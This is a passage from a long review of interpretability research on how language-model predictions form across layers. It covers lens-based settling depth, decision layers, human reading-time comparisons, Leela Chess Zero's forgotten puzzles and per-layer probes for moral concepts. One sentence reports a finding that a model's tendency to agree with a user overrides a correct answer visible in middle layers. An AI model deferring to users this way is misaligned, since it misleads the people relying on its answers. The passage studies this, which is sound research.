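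*Think Deep, Not Just Long* provides some independent evidence that the difference between function words and content words is partly real, though only from one example. It uses the logit lens, so its predictions cannot default to a learned constant. It defines settling depth as the first layer at which the lens's whole distribution comes close enough to the final one, measured by a symmetric variant of KL divergence. In one answer by GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, words such as "and" and "is" often settled in fairly shallow layers, while numbers after "+" or "=" and the symbols of the final answer settled much later. The number 13 began to appear at earlier layers once the model had written it.

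The results on facts are harder to attribute to the lens, because it does not output names of places and people by default. For correct three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. The third token is much easier to predict than the first, because the input already contains "New York" when the model predicts "City". Single-token answers appeared by about layer 15, which Gupta and colleagues took as a sign that longer names require more planning. But when the models recalled a wrong fact, longer answers did not take more layers than short ones.

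How late predictions settle depends on the model and the measure. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, counted a token as settled at the earliest layer from which the logit lens's top token stayed the same through the final layer. Across six models, the share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. The sample was only nine prompts, but the spread is a good reason not to assume that one model's settling depth applies to another.

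### Gathering the options, then choosing

Gupta and colleagues concluded from four tasks with a fixed set of answers that the model first gathers the valid options and then chooses between them. The tasks included MMLU, a broad exam with options A to D, and SST, in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt began with four worked examples. The model usually finished gathering the options within the first half of its layers, and they write that it then "deliberates" between them.

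The tuned lens clearly shows the first step, in which the option tokens climb from far down the vocabulary to the top few places. The second step is less clear. On MMLU, the leading letter in Pythia-6.9B kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the film reviews, "positive" was ahead on average until the last layer. These ranks are averages over many questions, so they can't show whether the model weighed the options on any single question.

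Gupta and colleagues tested the two steps without a lens, using activation patching. They ran the model on a film-review prompt, took the hidden state at the position where the answer starts, and copied it into the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with A, B, C or D when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it after the middle layers.

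The early result makes sense because the other positions still hold the exam question and its worked examples, so later attention layers can read from them and restore what the patch removed. When the patch is applied at higher layers, the copied state determines which set of answers the model uses, and the remaining layers don't undo this. Together, these results are good causal evidence that something changes at the answer position around the middle of the network.

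The patching result is much weaker evidence that the second half chooses between the options, because Gupta and colleagues measured only which set of options the answer came from. If the model nearly always answered "positive" when the copied state came from a glowing review, the choice was already in that state and the later layers only passed it on. If the answers bore no relation to the review, the model had not yet chosen at the patched layer. Checking which case holds would test the second step directly.

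They also used the lens to predict that the switch would happen at the first layer where the answer options ranked above all other tokens. This worked in three of the four models. In Llama3-8B, the predicted layer was too late, because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked near the top for film reviews, and lower-case letters sometimes displaced capitals on MMLU. The model had apparently narrowed its predictions to the right kind of answer before the lens showed exactly the permitted tokens at the top.

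### A single decisive layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, make a sharper claim, that a model commits to its option at one particular layer. They tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using 100 questions from each set and four options per question. At every layer they ranked the four option letters with the logit lens. They then took the letter the model finally chose, averaged its rank over the questions, and looked for the layer where this average improved most:

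$$\ell_{\mathrm{HDL}} = \arg\max_\ell \left[\,\overline{\mathrm{rank}}_{\ell-1} - \overline{\mathrm{rank}}_{\ell}\,\right]$$

This definition selects a layer for any curve, even a gradual one. The letter the model finally chooses has an average rank of about 2.5 while the order is random and rank 1 at the end, so it has to climb somewhere, and one step will be the largest. How much of the climb happens at the selected layer is more informative. The last column below calculates this from the published ranks as the improvement at that layer divided by the distance to first place just before it. The accuracies are for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions.

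| Model | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy at the layer | Final accuracy | Share of the climb, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 94–99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 44–69% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 54–68% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 34–60% |

Almost all of the change in Qwen's accuracy happens at layer 25 on all four sets, and accuracy barely moves afterwards. In the other three models, accuracy changes steeply over a stretch of layers and then continues to change a good deal. Llama's accuracy changes most steeply at layer 18 on three of the sets, then rises by another 0.14 to 0.17. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the steepest change is at layer 23, and accuracy then falls by 0.09. With only 100 questions, that fall could easily be chance.

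Before the decisive layer, accuracy is mostly close to the 25% expected by chance, although Mistral is well above it on two sets. This fits poorly with the idea that the model reaches a shallow verdict first and a better one later. Guesses based on word associations should beat chance on everyday-knowledge questions, and guesses that favoured tempting wrong answers should do worse than chance. Scores near 25% suggest that the model has no verdict yet, or only a bias such as favouring A. The ranking of the four letters may also mean very little at that depth, because one of them always ranks above the other three, even if all four are thousands of places down the vocabulary.

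Alternatively, the model may have already found the answer but not yet turned it into a letter. It might work out at layer 20 that the answer is "a bank" and match this to option C at layer 25. The logit lens on the letters would show nothing until layer 25. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that they didn't track other forms of the same option, such as "b" or "second".

Their own test of different labels fits this explanation. On one question set, Qwen's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.70 at layer 25 with the labels A to D, and finished at 0.72. With roman numerals on the same questions, it rose from 0.27 to 0.57 at that layer and then continued up to 0.77. Much more of the rise came after layer 25 when only the labels changed, so at least part of the step has to do with producing the label.

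The layer stayed the same when they changed the number of options from four to three or five. It also stayed the same in seven of eight comparisons after they fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on thousands of questions. In the eighth, Llama's layer on SuperGPQA moved from 23 to 18, in line with its layer on the other datasets. They call the layer a property of the architecture, but in four models with broadly similar architectures, it falls anywhere from 0.56 to 0.80 of the way through the network. It seems more likely that each model acquires the layer in training and that light fine-tuning doesn't move it.

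### Do harder questions settle later?

The first broad tests found no sign that harder questions need more of a model's later layers, although they should if those layers do the difficult reasoning. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* measured how strongly each layer affected later layers' work on subsequent tokens, then averaged the layer numbers using these effects as weights. The average was about the same for all difficulty levels of a mathematics benchmark, and for questions that combine different numbers of facts.

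Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared everyday sentence completion, school arithmetic and competition mathematics in twelve models of the Qwen2.5 family. One of their measures was the layer at which the divergence between the logit lens and the final output falls below half its maximum. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, which has 64 layers, this was layer 60 for sentence completion, 57 for arithmetic and 59 for competition problems, so by this measure the harder tasks didn't use more depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that the measure can be unstable, and in one small model it gave layers 20, 1 and 24. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use more of their depth either.

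However, averages over whole solutions may hide an effect, because most tokens in a solution to a hard problem are easy to predict and only a few depend on the difficult steps. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* by using short family stories whose answer is a single token. In a typical story, Michael's son is John and John's sister is Elizabeth. The text stops just before the word for Elizabeth's relation to Michael, and the model has to predict "daughter". They varied the chain from two to ten relations, with 100 stories for each length, and read the middle layers with the logit lens.

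In most of the smaller models Curth and colleagues tested, the correct answer began to emerge at the same layer for short and long chains. In some of the largest, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it emerged several layers earlier for short chains. This is some evidence, which they describe as limited, that answers to harder questions settle at later layers, at least in larger models and on this task.

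They also used patching to see when information moves between words. They changed one relation in a story, then restored the original hidden state at a single position and layer and checked whether the original answer came back. In longer stories, the information left the changed word's position at earlier layers, so the models generally used more layers to combine information across the text. The information also reached the final position earlier in longer stories with only brothers and sisters, but not in those with more varied relations.

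Training can strengthen the effect. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories. When they updated every weight, the correct answer emerged in clearly later layers for longer chains, but the models lost their general ability to model language and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When they updated only small additions to the attention blocks, the models handled longer chains and, except for the smaller Pythia models, kept most of their general ability. The lens then showed no difference in depth between easy and hard stories, although patching showed that the models still used more layers to combine information in harder ones.

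The last layers make it harder to measure when an answer settles, because in almost all the models they spread probability back out over other tokens. Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first for up to 50% of the ten-relation stories at some middle layers, but for only 10% at the last layer, where its top prediction was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the model needed a different prompt format.

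Even a reliable delay wouldn't show that hard questions need extra steps of reasoning. Suppose a wrong answer starts with an advantage of 2 in log-odds, and every layer adds a fixed amount s for the right one:

$$\text{log-odds after layer } \ell = -2 + s\,\ell$$

If s is 0.2 on an easy question and 0.1 on a hard one, the right answer takes the lead at layer 10 on the easy question and at layer 20 on the hard one. The layers do the same kind of work on both questions, but the evidence is weaker on the hard one. In a 40-layer model, the right answer would also end with a smaller lead on the hard question, 2 instead of 6. Curves that cross later on harder questions are therefore as consistent with a running total as with a chain of steps.

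### Which kind of stage the curves support

The case for descriptive stages is good. Option tokens rise before the final answer settles, and content words mostly settle late. Measurements that don't use a lens also show a change around the middle of the network. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* compares the direction of each layer's update in Llama 3.1 70B with that of the residual stream it is added to. Over much of the first half, the updates tend to point against the stream, which suggests that they remove information. Around the middle they begin to point along it, and at about the same depth the logit lens starts to approach the final output.

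The patching test with film reviews and exam questions is the one solid piece of evidence for functional stages. It shows that the model settles what kind of answer to give in roughly the first half of its layers. The matching claim, that the second half chooses between the options, is still supported mainly by the ranks. None of these experiments removed an early prediction to see whether the later layers needed it, so they don't directly support the idea of serial stages.

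## Questions on which an intuitive wrong answer competes with the right one

If a model's early layers produce an intuitive answer and later layers correct it, this should be easiest to see on questions where we know the intuitive answer in advance. Psychologists have many such questions. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

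Hu and Franke gave language models questions of this type, known as cognitive reflection tasks, and added statements to the prompt to encourage deeper or shallower thinking. The statements, which concerned personality or someone's physical, metabolic or social situation, seemed to shift the models' preferences between the intuitive answer and the correct one. The early lead that the logit lens showed for the intuitive answer is weak evidence by itself, because some wrong answer may lead on any question before the model has processed the text. A better test also includes questions without a tempting wrong answer, as Hu and colleagues' 2025 study did.

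### Capitals, whales and syllogisms

They tested 18 language models, from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, and two small vision models. Five of their six domains pair a right answer with one particular wrong answer:

| Domain | Example with a tempting wrong answer | Right | Tempting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | "The capital of Illinois is" | Springfield | Chicago |
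| Capitals, recognition | The same, after a sentence that names both cities | Springfield | Chicago |
| Animal categories | "A whale is a type of" | mammal | fish |
| Gender bias | Someone in a stereotypically male profession is "somebody's grandmother" | woman | man |
| Syllogisms | A valid argument with a conclusion that clashes with everyday belief | valid | invalid |

Items like these make up the Competitor condition. In the NoCompetitor condition, the first answer that comes to mind is the right one, as when a salmon is classified as a fish. The sixth domain, recognising objects in distorted images, has no paired wrong answers, so it served only for a comparison with human data.

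Hu and colleagues measured two things. "Change of mind" captures how strongly a forward pass favours the tempting answer before it turns to the right one. "Time to decision" is the layer after which the leading answer no longer changes, which makes it a settling depth for a choice between two answers. Write d for the log-odds of the right answer over the tempting one, as the logit lens shows it after each layer. A simple way to put the two ideas into symbols is

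$$\mathrm{change\ of\ mind} = \max\left(0,\; -\min_{\ell} d_\ell\right) \quad \text{when } d_L > 0$$

$$\mathrm{time\ to\ decision} = \min\left\{\ell : d_k \text{ has the same sign as } d_L \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\right\}$$

The second line has to use the earliest such layer, because the last layer always meets the condition. In the invented Illinois table, the log-odds fall to −1.6 at layer 20 and are positive again by layer 28. The change of mind is therefore about 1.6, and the time to decision is somewhere between layers 21 and 28.

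The main result is that models initially favoured the tempting answer in the cases where we would expect people to feel torn. The gender-bias and syllogism domains were exceptions: change of mind was no higher for items with a tempting wrong answer than for those without one. The syllogism result weakens the case that later layers correct an intuition by reasoning, because judging whether a conclusion follows from two premises takes more reasoning than anything else in the table, while recalling a capital takes hardly any.

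Word frequency might explain both the result and its exceptions. In the capitals and animal domains, the intuitive wrong answer is usually the more familiar word. If a lens shows frequent tokens in the early layers whatever the question, as it seems to do on ordinary text, "fish" will lead early for both whales and salmon, and the leading answer will change in later layers only for whales. In the gender and syllogism domains, where the difference was missing, both conditions use the same two answers, so a general preference for "man" or "valid" can't easily create a difference between the conditions. The domains also differ in other ways, so this is only a suspicion. Measuring the log-odds of Chicago and Springfield after unrelated prompts would test it.

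The results also varied unexpectedly with model size. Mid-sized models switched from a wrong answer to the right one in both conditions, so their early layers often favoured wrong answers that had no intuitive appeal. The largest model whose curves Hu and colleagues plotted favoured the right capital throughout. If every forward pass began with an intuitive guess, one should have appeared in that model's early layers too, unless it was too brief or too weak for the lens to detect.

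### Two influences that run side by side

Even a clean reversal, free of any bias in the lens, could arise without one stage correcting another. Suppose that every layer of a model adds two amounts to the log-odds. An association with the tempting answer adds −1 at layer 1, −0.5 at layer 2, −0.25 at layer 3 and so on, halving each time. Evidence for the right answer adds +0.3 at every layer. Both depend only on the question, and neither uses anything the other has produced. After n layers, the total is

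$$\text{log-odds} = -2\,(1 - 0.5^n) + 0.3\,n$$

| Layer | Association so far | Evidence so far | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| 2 | −1.50 | +0.60 | −0.90 |
| 4 | −1.88 | +1.20 | −0.68 |
| 6 | −1.97 | +1.80 | −0.17 |
| 7 | −1.98 | +2.10 | +0.12 |
| 12 | −2.00 | +3.60 | +1.60 |

The intuitive wrong answer has its largest lead at layer 2, and the right answer overtakes it at layer 7. By the definitions above, this model has a change of mind of 0.9 and a time to decision of 7 layers. Yet no layer responds to the early lead or corrects it. The lead reverses because evidence for the right answer keeps accumulating after the association stops adding support for the wrong one.

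The same formula reproduces much of what Hu and colleagues found. If we remove the association, as in the NoCompetitor condition, the right answer leads from layer 1. If we keep it, changing the strength of the evidence has an effect similar to changing model size. With evidence of only 0.1 per layer, a 12-layer model still favours the tempting answer by 0.8 at the last layer. With 1.1 per layer, the right answer leads from the start. The lead switches from the tempting answer to the right one only at strengths in between. The formula doesn't explain why mid-sized models also switched answers between layers when there was no competitor, but a biased lens or some other source of early error could.

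I know of no reason to think real models follow this formula, and the halving is arbitrary. But a correction could produce the same curve, so testing more questions or more models of the same kind won't show which of the two is happening.

### Comparing the curves with human hesitation

Hu and colleagues then tested whether these curves predict how people behave on the same questions. They had 56 people type the capitals of 42 places, and recorded accuracy, response time and signs of hesitation such as backspaces. Another 41 people chose between two cities by pressing a key. For the animals, they reused recordings of 108 people moving a mouse towards one of two categories. A person who ends on "mammal" may first drift towards "fish", and the area between the mouse's path and a straight line measures the size of that drift. They also reused data on 192 syllogisms and 17 sets of distorted images.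 They had no human data for the gender-bias questions.

The path through a model's layers might predict human response times only because it correlates with the model's final probabilities. For example, the model might be less confident about Illinois than about Texas at the last layer, and people might also take longer over Illinois. To control for this, Hu and colleagues first fitted a regression with four measures from the final layer: the entropy (how spread out the probabilities are), the rank and log probability of the right answer, and its log-odds over the wrong one. They then added one measure of the path, such as change of mind, and compared the two regressions with a Bayes factor, which is the ratio of how well they account for the data, with a penalty for the extra term.

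Many of the path measures improved the predictions, including in the image domain and when the baseline came from the middle layer instead of the last one. For the models that have a tuned lens, the measures explained similar amounts of variation with either lens. Many combinations of model, measure and human behaviour showed almost no relationship. Hu and colleagues didn't consider this a problem because they never expected every measure to predict every behaviour. Larger models predicted human behaviour better on syllogisms and on choosing between two capitals, but worse on animals.

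The size of the Bayes factors is harder to trust. For capitals and animals, the regression allows for some people being slower than others, but not for some questions being slower for reasons unrelated to the model. Each model supplies only one curve for Illinois, but the regression treats several dozen people's responses to Illinois as separate evidence about that curve. The problem is worst for the animals, because there are only 19. The four baseline measures and all their interactions use 16 coefficients, including the intercept, unless some drop out. That leaves very little variation between animals for a new measure to explain, and with so many participants, even a chance match could look convincing. The syllogism analysis is safer in this respect because it allows for differences between items.

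Even if the relationship is real, it wouldn't favour stages over a running total. In the side-by-side example, reducing the evidence from 0.3 to 0.2 per layer increases the tempting answer's early lead from 0.9 to 1.15 and delays the switch from layer 7 to layer 10. If people also hesitate longer when their evidence is weaker, the model's change of mind and time to decision will both predict people's response times. The path could even predict them better than the final answer does, because it contains information about the tempting answer's strength that the last layer no longer shows.

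### Reading times and depth

There is much more human data on reading than on trick questions. People spend longer on words that are hard to predict, and psycholinguists measure this with surprisal, the negative log probability of a word given the text before it. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) calculated surprisal after every layer of models with up to 66 billion parameters and tested which layers best predicted 15 sets of human data.

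Relatively fast measures mostly matched early layers, while slower ones mostly matched later layers. The fast measures included gaze duration, the time the eyes spend on a word before moving on, and self-paced reading, in which people press a button to see each word. The slower ones included the Maze task, in which people choose which of two words continues the sentence, and the N400, a brain signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The table gives some of the tuned-lens scores, averaged over models. A higher score means that surprisal from those layers added more to the prediction.

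| Text | Human measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | Self-paced reading | 16.9 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Natural Stories | Maze | 9.7 | 24.2 | 39.6 |
| UCL sentences | Gaze duration | 16.3 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| UCL sentences | N400 | 11.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Filler sentences | Self-paced reading | 8.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Filler sentences | Gaze duration | 8.9 | 12.9 | 14.0 |

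The Natural Stories rows are especially useful because both measures come from the same text. In the filler sentences, even the fast measures match later layers best, which counts against the idea that early layers resemble the first moments of human reading and late layers the later ones. When Kuribayashi and colleagues added further measures, such as the time readers spend on a word when they return to it, they could no longer confirm that slower measures match later layers.

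They suggest that the match between depth and human measures may come from how much context each prediction uses, and have little to do with time. Surprisal from the early layers resembles that of a simple model that sees only the preceding word, while surprisal from the late layers resembles that of a large model that sees the whole text. Earlier studies suggest that people use more of the context in the Maze task than in ordinary reading. The amount of context used can increase smoothly from layer to layer, without any stages.

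Difficult grammar seems to change which layers best match human reading. In sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers first assume one structure and then have to adopt another. Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, found that deeper layers better captured the extra effort in such constructions. The change in a word's probability between the first and last layers also helped to predict reading times. That result is closer to what we would expect if a model made a guess and then corrected it, although it compares only two layers.

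Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, tested whether the timing of the change matters for each word. They followed a word's surprisal s through the L layers with the tuned lens, and calculated the average depth at which it changes, giving more weight to larger changes:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} v_\ell \, |s_\ell - s_{\ell-1}|}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |s_\ell - s_{\ell-1}|}, \qquad v_\ell = \frac{\ell - \tfrac{1}{2}}{L}$$

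If a word's surprisal drops from 8 to 4 in the first of four layers and then stays there, D is 0.125. If another word's surprisal drops from 8 to 4 by 1 in each layer, D is 0.5. Both words end up equally surprising, but the prediction of the second takes more layers to settle.

Across ten models and almost 82,000 words in eight collections of reading data, people read words with a higher D more slowly, and the word after them too. The effect was very small, with D improving predictions of reading time by only about 2% as much as ordinary surprisal did. It also varied a lot between collections, and for GPT-2 and Pythia the result depended on one collection each. But Riccio and Maturo ran two good controls. Shuffling the order of the layers removed the improvement, and untrained networks, which they could read only with the logit lens, didn't show it.

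They also tried measures much closer to those of Hu and colleagues, such as the layer with the largest single drop in surprisal and the settling depth, the point after which surprisal stays close to its final value (within 10% of its range). Neither improved the predictions on its own. A plain average of surprisal over all the layers did help, and adding D to that average brought little improvement that they could distinguish from chance. So reading seems to depend on how surprising a word is across all the layers, and there is no sign that a particular moment of decision matters.

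Their results also complicate the earlier finding that function words settle first. Among words with similar final surprisal, those that settled late were shorter, more common, and more often function words such as "and" and "in". "The" was common in both the early and the late group. Which words count as easy for the model therefore depends on their context and on what the comparison holds constant.

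Riccio and Maturo note that a later version of the tuned-lens paper describes the publicly released lenses as severely undertrained. This problem also affects earlier work by Kuribayashi and colleagues, who used the same lenses for their tuned-lens results, though their logit-lens results were broadly similar.

### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found a situation in which late layers systematically replace right answers with wrong ones. This shouldn't happen if late layers exist to correct early mistakes. The researchers gave models a series of labelled examples followed by a new case to label. In some prompts, the labels were all wrong in a consistent way. For example, every positive film review might be labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive".

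In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels were right or wrong. After that, it kept rising with correct labels but fell with false ones, because the model began to copy the false pattern. The split came at roughly the same layers for almost every task, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. Removing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy with false labels from 37% to 48%, while its accuracy with correct labels fell only from 66% to 64%.

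The strength of the effect varied by model. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. But Llama-2-7B did better at layer 19 than at its last layer on all 14 tasks. Tuning models to follow instructions didn't remove the effect.

Halawi and colleagues also identified which parts of GPT-J were responsible. Removing only the late attention heads helped almost as much as removing the late layers, while removing only the late feed-forward blocks barely helped. They then found heads that attend to earlier examples of the same kind and copy their labels. Removing just five of these heads reduced the gap between true and false labels by an average of 39%. This is much better evidence than a lens curve because it identifies components that do a particular job, most of them in the later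 layers.

Arguably, the model isn't making a mistake. If 40 examples in a row call every vegetable a sport, calling the next vegetable a sport may be the most sensible way to continue the text. The model's middle layers then give the true answer, and its late layers give the one that fits the prompt's pattern. Even then, the late layers are copying that pattern, which looks more like a shortcut than deliberation.

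Something similar seems to happen when a user pushes a model towards a wrong answer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, cite work by Wang and colleagues in which the correct answer can be read from the middle layers, but a tendency to agree with the user overrides it.

### Forgotten chess puzzles

The clearest example of this reversal comes from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, which Sandmann and colleagues studied. Leela normally combines a transformer with a search through possible moves, but the transformer also plays well by itself. The version they examined has 15 layers and represents each of the 64 squares as a token. They adapted the logit lens to show which move the network would choose if it stopped at any given layer.

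On one puzzle that the network solves, the sequence of moves it favours looks very much like a heuristic followed by something better. It favours queen moves at the input, greedy captures in the early layers, and moves that give check by layer 9. It selects the winning knight sacrifice only in the final output.

On other puzzles, the network finds the winning move in a middle layer but outputs a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met the same difficulty criteria. They also required the network to find the later moves of the solution when given the first, which makes it less likely that the middle layers had found the right move by luck. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaces the winning move with one that neither captures nor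 gives check.

Earlier work had shown that this network looks ahead, using its representation of a later move in the winning line to choose the first move. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this still happens in forgotten puzzles. One attention head carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first, and they cut only that connection, one of the head's 4,096. In 62% of the puzzles, this affected the winning move more than cutting the other 4,095 together. Among puzzles where look-ahead was clearly present and the winning move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer, cutting the connection removed that move from first place in 30%.

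In these puzzles, the network calculates the solution, and a general preference then outweighs it. The early and middle layers favour threats against the opponent, while the last layers put more weight on the safety of the network's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move is still ahead after the last attention block, so only the final feed-forward block can displace it.

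To test whether the preference for safety was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues changed the hidden states at layer 13, the second-to-last layer, so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. It also solved 34% of the puzzles the network had not solved at any layer, so the change does more than restore solutions the network had already found. It makes the network play more aggressively, which tends to help in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. The higher recovery rate for forgotten puzzles still suggests that the preference for safety was overriding solutions the network had calculated. The researchers don't claim to know how the network implements that preference.

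Training would have rewarded the winning moves in the forgotten puzzles, not the quiet ones, if these positions had come up. When the researchers ran the search that supplies the network's training targets on these puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the winning move. The network's preference for safety probably comes from ordinary games, where unsound sacrifices lose. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the version that stopped after layer 13 had a rating of 1670, and the full network had a rating of 2268. The last layer therefore makes the network much stronger overall, even though it gets some puzzles wrong that the layer before it had solved.

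## What trained probes find in the hidden states at each depth

A lens can follow Springfield and Chicago through the layers because both are words the model might output. It is less useful for checking whether a middle layer already represents an act as wrong or a person as jealous, because no particular word has to appear in the lens's ranking. A probe can test for such a property directly. Several 2026 studies trained probes at every layer to find where moral and emotional judgments form. They mostly found these properties across a wide range of layers, and the wording of the text often explains much of the result.

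### One probe per layer

To build a probe, researchers collect sentences with known labels, such as 1 for a wrong act and 0 for a neutral one. They run the model on each sentence and save the hidden state after every layer. For each layer ℓ they then fit a weight vector w and a number b:

$$p_\ell(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell)}}$$

Training adjusts w and b so that the correct labels get high probabilities, while the language model stays frozen. The layer's score is the probe's accuracy on sentences left out of its training. The researchers train a new probe for each layer.

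A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. If its accuracy at detecting a property rises from 0.55 at layer 5 to 0.95 at layer 12, the layers in between must have made that property easier to read. Many researchers go further and say the concept forms at the layer where accuracy peaks.

That step is risky. The text determines the label, so the early hidden states, taken together, already contain the information in some form. Accuracy also depends on which position the probe reads. A probe at the last token will find little until attention has moved the information there, even if it was already present at another word. And because each layer adds to the residual stream, a property tends to remain readable until some layer removes it. Accuracy then stays high over many layers, and the highest-scoring layer may differ from the others only by chance.

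### Four controls

A high score can come from the probe, the wording or luck, as well as from what the model represents. Researchers use four main controls to tell these apart. The numbers below are invented examples for a 40-layer model and a probe that separates wrong acts from neutral ones.

| Test accuracy | Layer 4 | Layer 16 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
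| Shuffled labels | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Control task | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sentences whose words give no clue | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Probe trained at layer 4 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained at layer 16 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The shuffled-label control retrains the probe on randomly assigned labels. A probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels on a few dozen sentences, so its accuracy on the training sentences is uninformative. On new sentences, the retrained probe's accuracy should fall to about 0.5. Repeated shuffles also show how well the best of many layers can do by luck. A probe that guesses on 16 test sentences gets at least 12 right about 4% of the time. If the scores of 16 layers were independent, the best layer would reach that level in nearly half of experiments.

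Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. In this example, a coin toss would give each verb a label that stays the same in the training and test sentences. The model can't have learned these labels, so accuracy above 0.5 shows how well the probe can memorise each verb's label. Selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, is 0.06 at layer 4 and 0.23 at layer 16. Memorising verbs could therefore account for nearly all of the accuracy at layer 4.

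Removing surface features is a more direct test of the same suspicion. The researcher tests the probe on sentences in which each word appears equally often in descriptions of wrong and neutral acts, and the layer-4 probe's accuracy drops almost to chance. A simpler test compares the probe with a classifier that is given only which words occur.

The last two rows show probes tested on layers they were not trained on. The layer-16 probe still works at layer 28, so these layers seem to represent the property similarly. The layer-4 probe fails at later layers, perhaps because it relied on a surface cue. But it would also fail if the later layers held the same information in different coordinates, as in the earlier swapped-axes example. Failed transfer therefore counts as evidence of a surface cue only when another control supports that explanation.

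### Loaded words and their context

A moral probe can reach high accuracy by relying on individual words. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers, using sentence pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The probes' accuracy, averaged over all layers, levelled off at about 0.95 partway through the model's training. But a classifier given only individual words scored 0.86 on the same pairs.

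In a harder set of pairs, the action stays the same and a milder word changes. For example, someone lies to her parents either to "protect" her brother or to "humiliate" him, or a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three of the four kinds of pair and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost no contrasting words with the others. The probe scored 0.848 and the word classifier 0.598. This is good evidence that the hidden states represent how words combine, not only which words occur.

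These probes also give the best evidence that depth matters. They could read the loaded words throughout the network, but they read the context-dependent pairs best near the middle, at layers 8 to 10 during training and layer 7 in the finished model. This is consistent with the model needing several layers to combine the words. It doesn't show that the model has reached a verdict by those layers, because the model was not asked to give one.

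When a probe's accuracy is near its ceiling at every layer, it can't show differences between layers. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the hidden states and looked for the smallest tested amount that pushed the probe's accuracy below 0.6. For the loaded words, this averaged 1.4 in the early layers and 10 in the late ones. These figures overstate any increase in how firmly the concept is established, because the hidden states grow about eightfold with depth, so the same noise disturbs a late state much less. When the noise was scaled to the size of the states, late layers tolerated only about twice as much as early ones.

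A companion paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), trained a separate probe for each of six moral themes, including care, fairness and loyalty. All six were accurate from the first layer. The lowest score at any layer was 87.5%, or about two mistakes on 16 test sentences, so small differences between layers mean little. Probes on the untrained model scored 0.51, which shows that the information comes from training. Six probes for non-moral properties, such as tense and topic, also reached 100% at their best layers, so high accuracy from the first layer is not special to morality.

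The weight vectors of the six moral probes pointed partly in the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral probes. Reblitz-Richardson notes that this shared part could reflect emotional charge instead of morality. The cosine ranged only from 0.22 to 0.27 across the layers, so it doesn't indicate a boundary either.

### Rules, consequences and question templates

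A direction found at almost every layer may reflect something as simple as how a question begins. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whether actions were acceptable. Half the questions mentioned a social rule, and the other half asked the model to consider "the outcomes and effects on those involved". At each layer, Shi trained one probe to tell the two framings apart and another to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

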